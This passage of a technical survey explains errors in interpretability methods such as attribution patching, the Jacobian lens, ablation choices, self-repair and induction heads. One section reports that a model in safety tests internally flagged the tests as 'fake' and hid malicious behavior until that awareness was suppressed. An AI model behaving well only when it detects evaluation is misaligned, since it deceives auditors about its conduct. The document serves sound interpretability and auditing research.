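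In the attention example, the second derivative at s = 5 is −0.0066 and δ is −8, so the omitted term is −0.21. The original estimate was −0.05, which gives a reliability score of about 4, a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable. Adding the omitted term gives −0.26, which is closer to the true −0.95 but still leaves out most of the effect, because the curvature changes as s falls from 5 to −3.

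Splitting the patch into smaller steps deals with this. The analyst moves the activation part of the way, recomputes the gradient and second-order term there, and adds up the results. Five steps give −0.97 in the example. In theory, the remaining error falls with the square of the number of steps.

Zhang and Wang also tested how well the score finds bad estimates in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if it was off by more than 50%. With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of all components and caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged components had bad estimates. The score did much better once they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest changes or the smallest effects. In another analysis of the same model, the same threshold flagged only 7% of components, so how much work the score saves depends heavily on the setting.

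### A head that drops out of the circuit

Attribution patching can underestimate a component that matters to an explanation, as it did for one attention head in the indirect object identification task. Zhang and Wang ranked GPT-2 Small's 144 heads by exact effect over 50 prompts. Head L4H11, in the fifth layer, came 7th with an effect of 0.765. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174, less than a quarter of the exact value, and ranked it 27th.

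The published 26-head circuit for this task includes L4H11, but an analyst who built a circuit of that size from the estimated ranking would have missed this head by one place. The ranking itself would not have looked wrong, because the other 25 places went to heads that belong there by exact effect. L4H11's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold. The second-order correction raised its estimated effect to 0.404, which is only about half the true effect but enough to move it up to 12th place.

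The correction hardly changes the ranking over all heads. Zhang and Wang measured agreement using Kendall's tau, which ranged from 0.35 to 0.72 for attribution patching. At these values, the method orders a random pair of heads correctly roughly 68% to 86% of the time, and the correction adds at most one percentage point. The correction helps mostly near the cutoff for including a head in the circuit, which is where accuracy matters most for a safety claim that depends on a complete list of parts.

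### Where correction fails

Zhang and Wang also measured the errors, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five heads with the largest true effects on each task. The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), factual recall, and "greater-than", in which a model should complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
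|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-2 Small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
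| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error on IOI. A correction can overshoot when the change is too large for the curvature at the starting point to be a useful guide. The same happens with the attention formula from a different starting point. If s starts at 1 and falls by 8, the gradient predicts a change of −1.57 and the corrected estimate is −4.48, but the true change is −0.73. An analyst who applied the one-step correction everywhere would have made the Pythia results worse without knowing it. Comparing the one-step results with those from several steps would have revealed the problem.

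On factual recall, the correction helps only slightly, even with five steps. If curvature were the only cause of the error, the error should approach zero as the number of steps grows, but it doesn't appear to. Zhang and Wang also tried integrated gradients, an older method that should converge on the true effect too. On the three smaller models, its errors for factual recall were within about half a percentage point of those of the five-step correction. On IOI in Pythia-410M, its error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. Perhaps the score changes abruptly somewhere that both methods step over, or perhaps the estimates and the exact patches differ in some other way. In either case, correcting for curvature does not make factual recall estimates trustworthy, so exact patching is still necessary.

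### Why the estimated bound is not a guarantee

For the one-step correction, Zhang and Wang proved an error bound:

|error after correction| ≤ L × ‖δ‖³ ÷ 6

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the change, and L is an upper bound on how quickly the Hessian changes along the path from the old activation to the new one. The proof holds for one component, one prompt and one patch, if the Hessian is smooth enough along that path.

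Nobody knows L for a real model. Zhang and Wang estimated it by computing the Hessian's product with δ at the start, middle and end of the path, and taking the fastest change they saw. The Hessian may change faster between those points, or in a direction they did not examine, so their estimate is a lower bound on L. A guarantee needs an upper bound.

The actual error stayed within the resulting bound in 82% of 2,877 cases in GPT-2 and 95% of 4,152 cases in Gemma-2-2B. A true bound would hold in every case. The failures in GPT-2 were concentrated in the first layer, so an analyst who relied on the bound would have been systematically overconfident about early components. Where the bound held, it was typically 3.4 times the actual error in GPT-2 and 7.6 times in Gemma. A guarantee would need a proven limit on L, which is a task for formal verification.

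Even then the bound would cover only single components. When an analyst patches several components at once, their interactions add terms that the single-component estimates leave out. Zhang and Wang therefore do not claim that accurate estimates make a circuit complete.

### Alternatives to the plain gradient

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the starting point with the average slope along the path. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, multiplying the exact average by δ gives the exact effect. In practice, an analyst estimates the average by sampling the slope at a limited number of points. In the attention example, ten equal steps give −0.93, compared with the true effect of −0.95.

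Integrated gradients requires a lot of computation because each component needs its own path. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head take 10,240 backward passes for a single prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor. They compared integrated gradients with their five-step correction on nine tasks with smaller models, using the same amount of computation for both. Seven comparisons were statistical ties, and the correction did better in the other two. A version of integrated gradients that needs less computation moves all components along their paths together, but it mixes each component's effect with its interactions with the others.

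GIM changes how gradients pass through the softmax. When one attention weight falls, the others must rise, and if they bring in similar information, they largely make up for what was lost, so the gradient is small. GIM removes the part of the gradient that reflects this compensation. That can reveal components that matter jointly, but it makes the estimate less like the effect of patching one component alone. Zhang and Wang found GIM significantly worse than attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons of individual heads. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, its error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for the plain gradient. GIM is meant to find connections that form a faithful circuit, so these results count against it only as a way to estimate the effects of single components.

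Relevance propagation is designed to differ from the true gradient. *RelP* (2025) keeps the procedure and low compute requirements of attribution patching, but replaces the gradients with coefficients from rules for passing credit backward through a network. These rules treat the normalization divisor as a constant, and a neuron's nonlinear function as multiplication by a fixed number, its current output divided by its current input.

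A wrong derivative can predict a patch's effect better than the correct one, because a derivative is only accurate for very small changes. Take a neuron whose function is x ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which many current models use. At an input of 2, its output is 1.76 and its slope is 1.09. If a patch lowers the input to 0, the gradient predicts a change of −2.18. The relevance rule uses 1.76 ÷ 2 = 0.88 as the slope and predicts −1.76, which is exactly right, but the rule would be wrong for most other patches. Similarly, freezing the divisor causes errors in direct logit attribution but can make this kind of estimate less noisy. *RelP* reports closer agreement with activation patching than the plain gradient, but Zhang and Wang left it out of their comparison because it works with different units, so their results don't show which is better.

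### Learning from a few exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, from October 2026, takes a more empirical approach. It patches a small sample of components exactly, measures how far off their estimates were, and uses the result to adjust the others. On a single prompt this works as follows:

1. Estimate the effects of all the neurons in a layer with attribution patching.
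2. Patch a small sample exactly, drawn evenly from neurons with low and high estimates.
3. Add the sample's median error to the estimates of all the neurons that remain unmeasured.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on exact patches of the neurons with the largest estimates.

With 256 exact measurements per layer, this lowered the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time only on the neurons with the largest estimates. In the much larger Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 14% to 18%.

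Whether the adjustment helps depends on which neurons are sampled. When the researchers instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the adjustment increased the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on IOI in Gemma-2-9B. The usual practice of checking only the top of a ranking therefore gives a misleading picture of how accurate the rest is.

Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. On factual recall, where correcting for curvature had helped so little, the researchers took 13% to 18% of the heads, measured each one's average error on some prompts, and used it to correct that head's average estimate on others. The error in average effects across all heads, including those left uncorrected, fell by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. The same procedure raised the error by 52% for IOI in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, probably because the researchers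 had mostly measured heads on prompts where the heads' estimated effects were large, and the errors there did not represent the rest. The smaller average errors also did not establish that the corrected estimates were better at finding the ten most important heads.

For a claim about a few named components, exact patching is still the simplest remedy because it removes the approximation error and takes only modest compute. The corrections are more useful for the thousands of components that nobody will patch one by one. A claim that none of those components matters should rest on exact measurements of a random sample as well as on the estimates.

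### One linear map for every context

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a newer tool for reading a model's internal states that also relies on gradients. It turns the residual stream at an intermediate layer into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce, now or later. The older logit lens applies the output matrix directly to the intermediate vector, as though every layer used the same coordinates. The Jacobian lens first translates the vector into the final layer's coordinates.

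A Jacobian is a table of slopes that relates every number in one vector to every number in another. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues computed the slopes from the residual stream at that layer to the final residual stream, at the same position and all later ones. They averaged the results over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J per layer. For a vector h, the readout is

softmax(W × norm(J × h))

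where norm is the final normalization and W the output matrix. The matrix J stands in for all the layers that follow.

The lens combines two approximations. It replaces the later layers with a slope, as attribution patching does, and it uses the same slope in every context. Gurnee and colleagues average the slopes to separate a general tendency to mention a concept from the use of that concept on one prompt. But the average represents a general tendency only if the individual slopes are informative.

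In safety tests of a model's conduct, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the lens's readouts, a sign that the model represented the test as artificial even though its output didn't mention this. Suppressing those representations sometimes brought out hidden malicious behavior. If a lens missed such words, an auditor could wrongly trust the model's good conduct.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Either these layers contain nothing a model could put into words, or the lens fails to detect what is there. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) tested this by changing only how the slopes are computed.

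*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* keeps the averaging procedure but replaces the plain gradients with relevance propagation rules, including the frozen normalization divisor. On the word "Jordan" in a sentence about the athlete Michael Jordan, the revised lens showed "basketball" at layer 4, while the original first showed it at layer 20. On "Verona", the revised lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the original ranked it below 1,000th. At least some of the noise therefore came from the lens rather than the model.

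A readout that makes sense to a person could still be irrelevant to the model's computation, so the researchers also removed the directions that each lens had identified. They tested the models on 30 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as identifying the country where sushi originated before giving its capital. On nearly all the models, removing the revised lens's directions reduced accuracy much more than removing the original's. The revised lens's advantage in readouts grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models tested, so a check on a small model would have missed the problem.

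Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, identified another source of noise in the average. Some token positions contribute very noisy gradients, but the original lens weights all positions equally, so a few extreme values can dominate. If 99 positions have a slope of 1 and one has a slope of −200, the mean is −1.01, which has the wrong sign for 99 of the 100 positions. Adding more prompts doesn't help if the same kinds of position keep producing extreme values.

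Their J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines the groups with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the groups that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses the relevance propagation rules and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

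These tests mostly measure whether a lens finds a concept the researchers already expect, while an auditor may be looking for one nobody has thought of. The J++ lens also still uses a single linear map per layer. In the attention example, the slope is 0.0066 at s = 5 and 0.25 at s = 0, and their average of about 0.13 is wrong for small changes at either point. A word in a readout can give an auditor a lead to test by intervention, but a word's absence is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

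## Does the value put in place of a removed component change the answer?

An exact patch avoids the errors of a gradient estimate, but its result still depends on the value that replaces the component's output. The same head can look essential to a behavior with one replacement value and irrelevant with another.

### Four kinds of ablation

| Ablation | Substitute for the component's output | What the analyst finds out |
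|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | What happens if the component writes nothing at all |
| Mean | Its average output over a reference set of prompts | Whether the variation in its output within that set matters |
| Resample | Its output on another prompt | Whether the difference between its outputs on the two prompts matters |
| Optimal | The constant that best preserves the model's predictions on the task | How well the model can do without any prompt-specific information from the component |

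Zero ablation also removes any constant offset that later layers rely on, which is partly why Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation. Mean and resample ablation remove only what varies among the reference prompts, so the choice of those prompts can matter as much as the choice of method.

### A refusal head that seems to do nothing

Suppose a model refuses a request whenever its refusal score is above 0. On every harmful prompt in a test set, one attention head adds 2 to the score and the rest of the model contributes −0.5, for a total of 1.5. On harmless prompts the head adds 0. An analyst now replaces the head's output on a harmful prompt:

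| Substitute | Head's contribution | Refusal score | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Mean over the harmful prompts | 2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Value from another harmful prompt | 2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Mean over an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Value from a harmless prompt | 0 | −0.5 | No |
| Zero | 0 | −0.5 | No |

An analyst who averaged over the harmful prompts would find that the head has no effect, because the average puts back the signal that the ablation should remove. The measurement is correct, but it only shows that the head doesn't help the model tell one harmful prompt from another. If the analyst concluded that the model's refusals don't depend on this head, a developer might see no danger in further training that alters the head.

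Zero ablation and resampling from harmless prompts give the same result here, but they can disagree. If the head added 2 on every prompt, harmful or not, zero ablation would still stop the refusals, while resampling from a harmless prompt would change nothing. By running both tests, an analyst can distinguish a head that detects harm from one that adds the same amount toward refusal on every prompt.

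### The published circuit under other tests

Real circuits show the same sensitivity. In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* retested the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, which had reached 87% of the full model's performance in the original study by Wang and colleagues. They had replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages over sentences containing three different names, using about seven sentences per template. They left the circuit's heads intact only at the token positions where the circuit needed them.

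Changing any of these choices changed the score:

- Values from single sentences gave lower scores than averages. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers ablated whole heads.
- Ablating connections (edges) gave substantially higher scores than ablating whole heads (nodes). Ablating a node changes what every later component reads from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them reads.
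- Averaging over more sentences steadily raised the score.
- Ignoring token positions lowered it.

With edge ablation at the specified positions, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit alone favored the correct name more strongly than the full model did. This combination best matches the original hypothesis, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and positions. No two of the seven earlier studies compared in the retest used the same methods.

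A second experiment used a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a program, so its true mechanism was known. The model calculates the proportion of characters so far that are x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input of a given length. Zero ablation destroys this information and breaks the model, so the connection belongs to the circuit. The same connection seems unnecessary under resample ablation, because the replacement value contains the same position information.

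Three automated methods had appeared to miss part of the true circuit in this model, but they used resample ablation, while the answer key assumed zero ablation. When the key matched the ablation and two of the methods were adapted to score edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. The paper concludes that the ablation partly defines the task. For IOI, it recommends zero ablation to find what makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation to find what determines which name it outputs.

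Work on newer models has found even larger differences. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used resample ablation to find circuits for completing a Python function's documentation, then retested some of them with mean ablation. Accuracy in the retest was 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B. Circuits that held up under other kinds of ablation generally kept most of the model's connections. Small circuits, which are the easiest to understand, may therefore be the most sensitive to the choice of replacement value.

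The choice of replacement value can also create a finding. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits seemed to work slightly better on the group of inputs from which the researchers had extracted them. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation (p ≤ 0.028) and in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it vanished, and in two models it reversed. The researchers concluded that it came from the resampled values rather than from real specialization.

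In the same paper, accuracy in models with at least 410 million parameters was 35% to 90% when the researchers zeroed components at the source, but at most 0.5% when they zeroed individual edges. In the IOI retest, edge ablation gave the higher scores, so neither level of ablation always gives higher scores.

The choice of replacement value sometimes makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied how models learn from examples to add one to every sum, so that 1 + 1 becomes 3. When the researchers ablated the heads responsible, the model returned to ordinary addition in every test case, whether they replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, averages or values specific to each problem. Such agreement is good evidence that a result doesn't depend on the substitute.

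Researchers may also settle for a weaker test because few circuits pass a stricter one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) used mean ablation to validate its circuits after early results showed that a resampling-based test was much harder to pass. It acknowledges that replacing activations with their averages can remove variation that the model needs.

### Choosing the best constant

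In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) argue that ordinary ablation mixes two kinds of damage, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the prompt, and only this loss measures how much the model needs the component. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or give later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

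Optimal ablation reduces spoofing by using the least harmful constant:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of loss(model with the component set to a, intact model)

The average is over prompts from the task, and the loss measures how much the predictions change. In practice, Li and Janson start from the component's mean output and adjust it by gradient descent.

"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" proves that replacing a component's output with the constant that minimizes average loss does at least as well as any other method that removes all information about the prompt. Zero and mean ablation also use a constant, so they can't do better than the best one. Resampling from randomly chosen prompts uses many values, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from those values, which can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. Since optimal ablation deletes just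 as much information, any additional damage from these methods must be spoofing, meaning that the replacement value misleads the rest of the model.

On the IOI task, the loss from optimal ablation for the median component was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss from random resampling and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. Most of the loss that these older methods measured for a typical component was therefore due to spoofing. Optimal ablation loss was 88.9% of the loss from resampling from a closely matched sentence, but such a sentence shares so much with the original that it can leak useful information.

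Optimal ablation also changes how well existing circuits compare with alternatives. Under the older methods, Li and Janson's search algorithm found IOI circuits with fewer edges than the published one and 84% to 85% less loss, which makes the published circuit look poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. For circuits of 1,000 edges, loss was 62% lower with optimal ablation than with mean ablation, so small circuits can account for more of the behavior than earlier tests suggested.

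But optimal ablation doesn't solve the problem of the refusal head. If the test set contains only harmful prompts, the best constant for that head is 2, and the ablation again has no effect. Although the constant can't carry information about a particular prompt, it can carry what is true of the whole task, such as "this request is harmful". A small effect under optimal ablation may therefore only reflect a narrow test set, though a large effect is strong evidence that the model needs the component's information.

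### Self-repair

Removing a component that matters in the intact model can have little effect, because later components make up for the loss. Wang and colleagues noticed this self-repair in the IOI circuit when they removed its three name mover heads and other heads took over. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing all three heads lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 in the intact model, because eight backup heads compensated.

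McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter language model recalling facts. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer contributed more to the right answer. Some later MLP layers also lowered the right answer's logit less than before. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

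Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. The model in the Hydra study was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the evidence to single heads in several model families, using ordinary text. They defined

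self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit. Removing it should lower the logit by 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is the actual change minus the expected change, or −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the experiments, the amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and the model sometimes did better without the head.

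Part of this repair comes from the normalization divisor alone. A head that supports the correct answer often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it usually lowers the divisor, from S to S′. If nothing else responds,

change in the logit = (S ÷ S′ − 1) × original logit + (S ÷ S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15 and the divisor falls so that S ÷ S′ = 1.02, removing the head in the example changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in the divisor therefore offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

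Rushing and Nanda estimated that repair through the divisor averaged around 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity. They treat the figure as a rough indication. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 because the raw values were too extreme to average.

The replacement value also affects this kind of repair. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor fell in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda suggest either freezing the divisor during the ablation or avoiding zero ablation. Freezing causes errors in direct logit attribution, but here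 it separates other components' responses from simple rescaling. Gong and colleagues also found that freezing made backup heads easier to identify.

Another part of self-repair comes from undoing the cancellation that misleads direct logit attribution. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response. The logit then falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has taken over the head's role. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to small groups of neurons, which differed from prompt to prompt.

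Layers may constantly correct one another, even without an ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, many layers write partly in the opposite direction to the layer just before them. When they deleted the earlier layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the deleted contribution, partly replacing it. They caution that deleting a whole layer's contribution is an extreme change, and that this compensation may have a separate cause from the usual correction. GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, so the field's standard test model may be a poor guide to how layers interact in other models.

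### Why removing one component at a time falls short

Suppose head A adds 2 to a score. Head B adds nothing while A is working but adds 1.8 when A's output is missing. Removing A lowers the score by 0.2, removing B has no effect, and removing both lowers the score by 2. The single-head effects add up to a tenth of the joint effect. An analyst who tested one head at a time would consider A nearly irrelevant and would have no reason to look at B.

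Gong and colleagues proved that a better score for the intact model can't always solve this problem. A fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a head that does nothing, and only an experiment that removes something else first can distinguish them. In the IOI circuit, removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

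Their method, conditional co-ablation, has three steps:

1. Measure the effect of removing each candidate head from the intact model.
2. Remove a known set of primary heads, such as the name movers, and measure each candidate's effect again.
3. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

The researchers scored each ranking by the probability that it places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single ablation and 0.665 for the best method based on the intact model. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage to the model's output. The score fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

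This method starts from a primary set, and an analyst searching for an unknown dangerous mechanism doesn't have one. Testing all combinations of heads quickly becomes impractical, because GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and current models have far more heads.

Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair seldom hides the important components of a circuit. An analyst only has to separate them from the unimportant ones, and a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when repair shrinks their effects. Borderline components can still be wrongly excluded. The argument is weaker for narrow tasks, where repair can be nearly complete. In the IOI example, removing three central heads reduced the model's logit difference by only 11%. A model may therefore use a suspected mechanism even if removing it has little effect.

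### States that the model never reaches

Patching can put a model into an internal state that no prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with geometry. If a model's normal activations fill a disk of radius 1 around the origin, patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disk because it is 1.41 from the center. They prove that, with enough patches, this will happen for almost any shape of normal region. They also find abnormal activations in practice with three popular methods, including sparse autoencoders.

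Such a state can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this can mislead an analyst who patches only one direction within an activation and leaves the rest alone. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2 × h₂ + h₃

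The input affects the output only through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. For x = 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. If the analyst patches in the value from x = 5 only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, the hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

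The patch uses the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂, which is never active on a real input. The result is exactly the same as patching h₃, so the analyst might wrongly conclude that the combined direction carries the signal.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They searched for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first in an IOI sentence, looking in an MLP layer that had seemed to contribute little to the task. Patching the best direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, slightly increased it. When they discarded the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the reduction fell to 13.5%. In the residual stream, where the circuit does carry the signal, discarding the corresponding part of a direction made little difference (the reduction was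 140.7% before and 127.5% after).

In related work on editing facts stored in a model, Makelov and colleagues showed that a small change to a layer's weights can alter a fact by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not that layer stores the fact. So if a developer edits a layer to suppress dangerous knowledge and the model's answers change, the change doesn't prove that the knowledge was in that layer or that it is gone.

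Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as real facts about how a network represents information and argue that the test would also reject genuine directions. In the example network, they apply the test to h₃, which everyone agrees carries the signal. After they discard the part that the output weights ignore, the patch produces 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly label h₃ an illusion.

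This counterexample depends on the direction's length. Discarding part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues don't rescale it. If it is rescaled to length 1, the patch produces 5 and h₃ passes. But the misleading direction then passes too, because this network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden units. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works in a real model.

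Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, compared with success rates of around 85% in their own work on another task. They take the low rate as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts the preference by nearly half is significant even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

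The comparison with the whole layer is the most persuasive evidence because it doesn't depend on how anyone splits the direction. A patch that works only when it combines part of one prompt's activation with the rest of another's shows what the layer can do, but a claim about the model's mechanism requires evidence of what the layer does on ordinary prompts.

Studies rarely state this assumption. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list the absence of dormant parallel pathways among the conditions for activation patching to support a causal claim. They examined ten hand-picked interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating such assumptions.

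An abnormal state doesn't always invalidate a result. Grant and colleagues call it harmless if later computations ignore the abnormal part, and "pernicious" if it activates hidden pathways or changes behavior in ways the experiment doesn't measure. The same state can be harmless for one claim and pernicious for another. For example, if two abnormal activations lead to the same output, a claim about the output may still hold even though a claim about the layers in between does not.

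They also tested a remedy in a 7-billion-parameter language model. While searching for a direction to patch, they added a penalty for activations that strayed from the normal range. This made the patched states more natural without making the intervention less accurate. They consider it a first step, because the penalty discourages all abnormal states without identifying the ones that would mislead an analyst.

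## Do findings from attention-only and simplified models carry over to full models?

Much of what researchers know about transformers comes from studying simplified stand-ins rather than from patching or ablating components of the full model. These stand-ins are either small models built without the parts that are hard to analyze or copies whose internal vectors the analyst has compressed. Even an exact measurement on a stand-in can lead to a wrong conclusion about the full model.

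### What removing the MLP layers makes solvable

Elhage and colleagues left biases, normalization and MLP layers out of their transformers. The biases matter least, because an extra input that always equals 1 can replace them. Dropping normalization removes the divisor, with the consequences described earlier. The biggest omission is the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

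An analyst can write out what remains of a one-layer model exactly:

logits = effect of the current token + sum over heads of (attention weight × effect of each attended token)

The first term covers pairs of adjacent tokens, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Each head adds three-token patterns, in which an earlier token and the current one together change the score of the next. Once the attention weights are fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so the analyst can find these effects by multiplying the weight matrices together.

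This analysis can predict mistakes. If one head attends to "keep" to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Where the head attends is determined separately from what it copies, so it can't raise the score of "mind" only after "in".

In a model with MLP layers, the effects of attention heads no longer simply add up. For example, if a neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, an input of 0.7 from one head alone produces nothing, but 0.7 from each of two heads produces 0.4, which neither head's separate effect explains. Elhage and colleagues estimated that their approach could explain less than a third of a full model's parameters, because many attention heads also interact with MLP layers.

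### How an induction head works

In two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found pairs of heads that continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, and each word is one token:

1. A first-layer head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now holds the information that "Mrs" came just before.
2. At the second "Mrs", a second-layer head computes a query that matches positions preceded by "Mrs".
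3. The head therefore attends to "Dursley".
4. It copies that token to the output, which raises the logit of "Dursley".

The second-layer head is the induction head. A one-layer model can't form one, because the head's attention score for a token must depend on the token before it, and only a head in an earlier layer can supply that information. The mechanism doesn't depend on which tokens are involved. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this with repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics are no help.

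### How strong the evidence was in larger models

Induction heads exist in large models, but it is harder to determine how much they explain there. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposes that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of its prompt to predict later ones. The paper measures in-context learning as the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token.

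"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Early in training, the drop in loss from early to late tokens in the context grew abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, just as induction heads formed. Neither change happened in ordinary one-layer models, but when the researchers altered the architecture so that one layer was enough for induction, in-context learning improved there too. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

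Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence by type of model:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations for large models, partly because of the computation required. It also warns about extrapolating from small models to much larger ones, and suggests that large models might have room for other kinds of cooperating heads that form at the same time as induction heads.

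Some researchers worry that in-context learning conceals mesa-optimization, in which a trained model runs an optimization process of its own. In the same paper, Olsson and colleagues reported no evidence of this and named induction heads as the main mechanism of in-context learning "at least in small models". Without that qualifier, the finding would also reassure readers about large models, where nobody had tested it.

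### What later ablations found

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models that have MLP layers and between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. The output of function vector heads represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Adding this output to a run with scrambled examples can make the model do the task anyway.

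They used mean ablation on 1% to 20% of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap widened in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, which seemed to support the older view.

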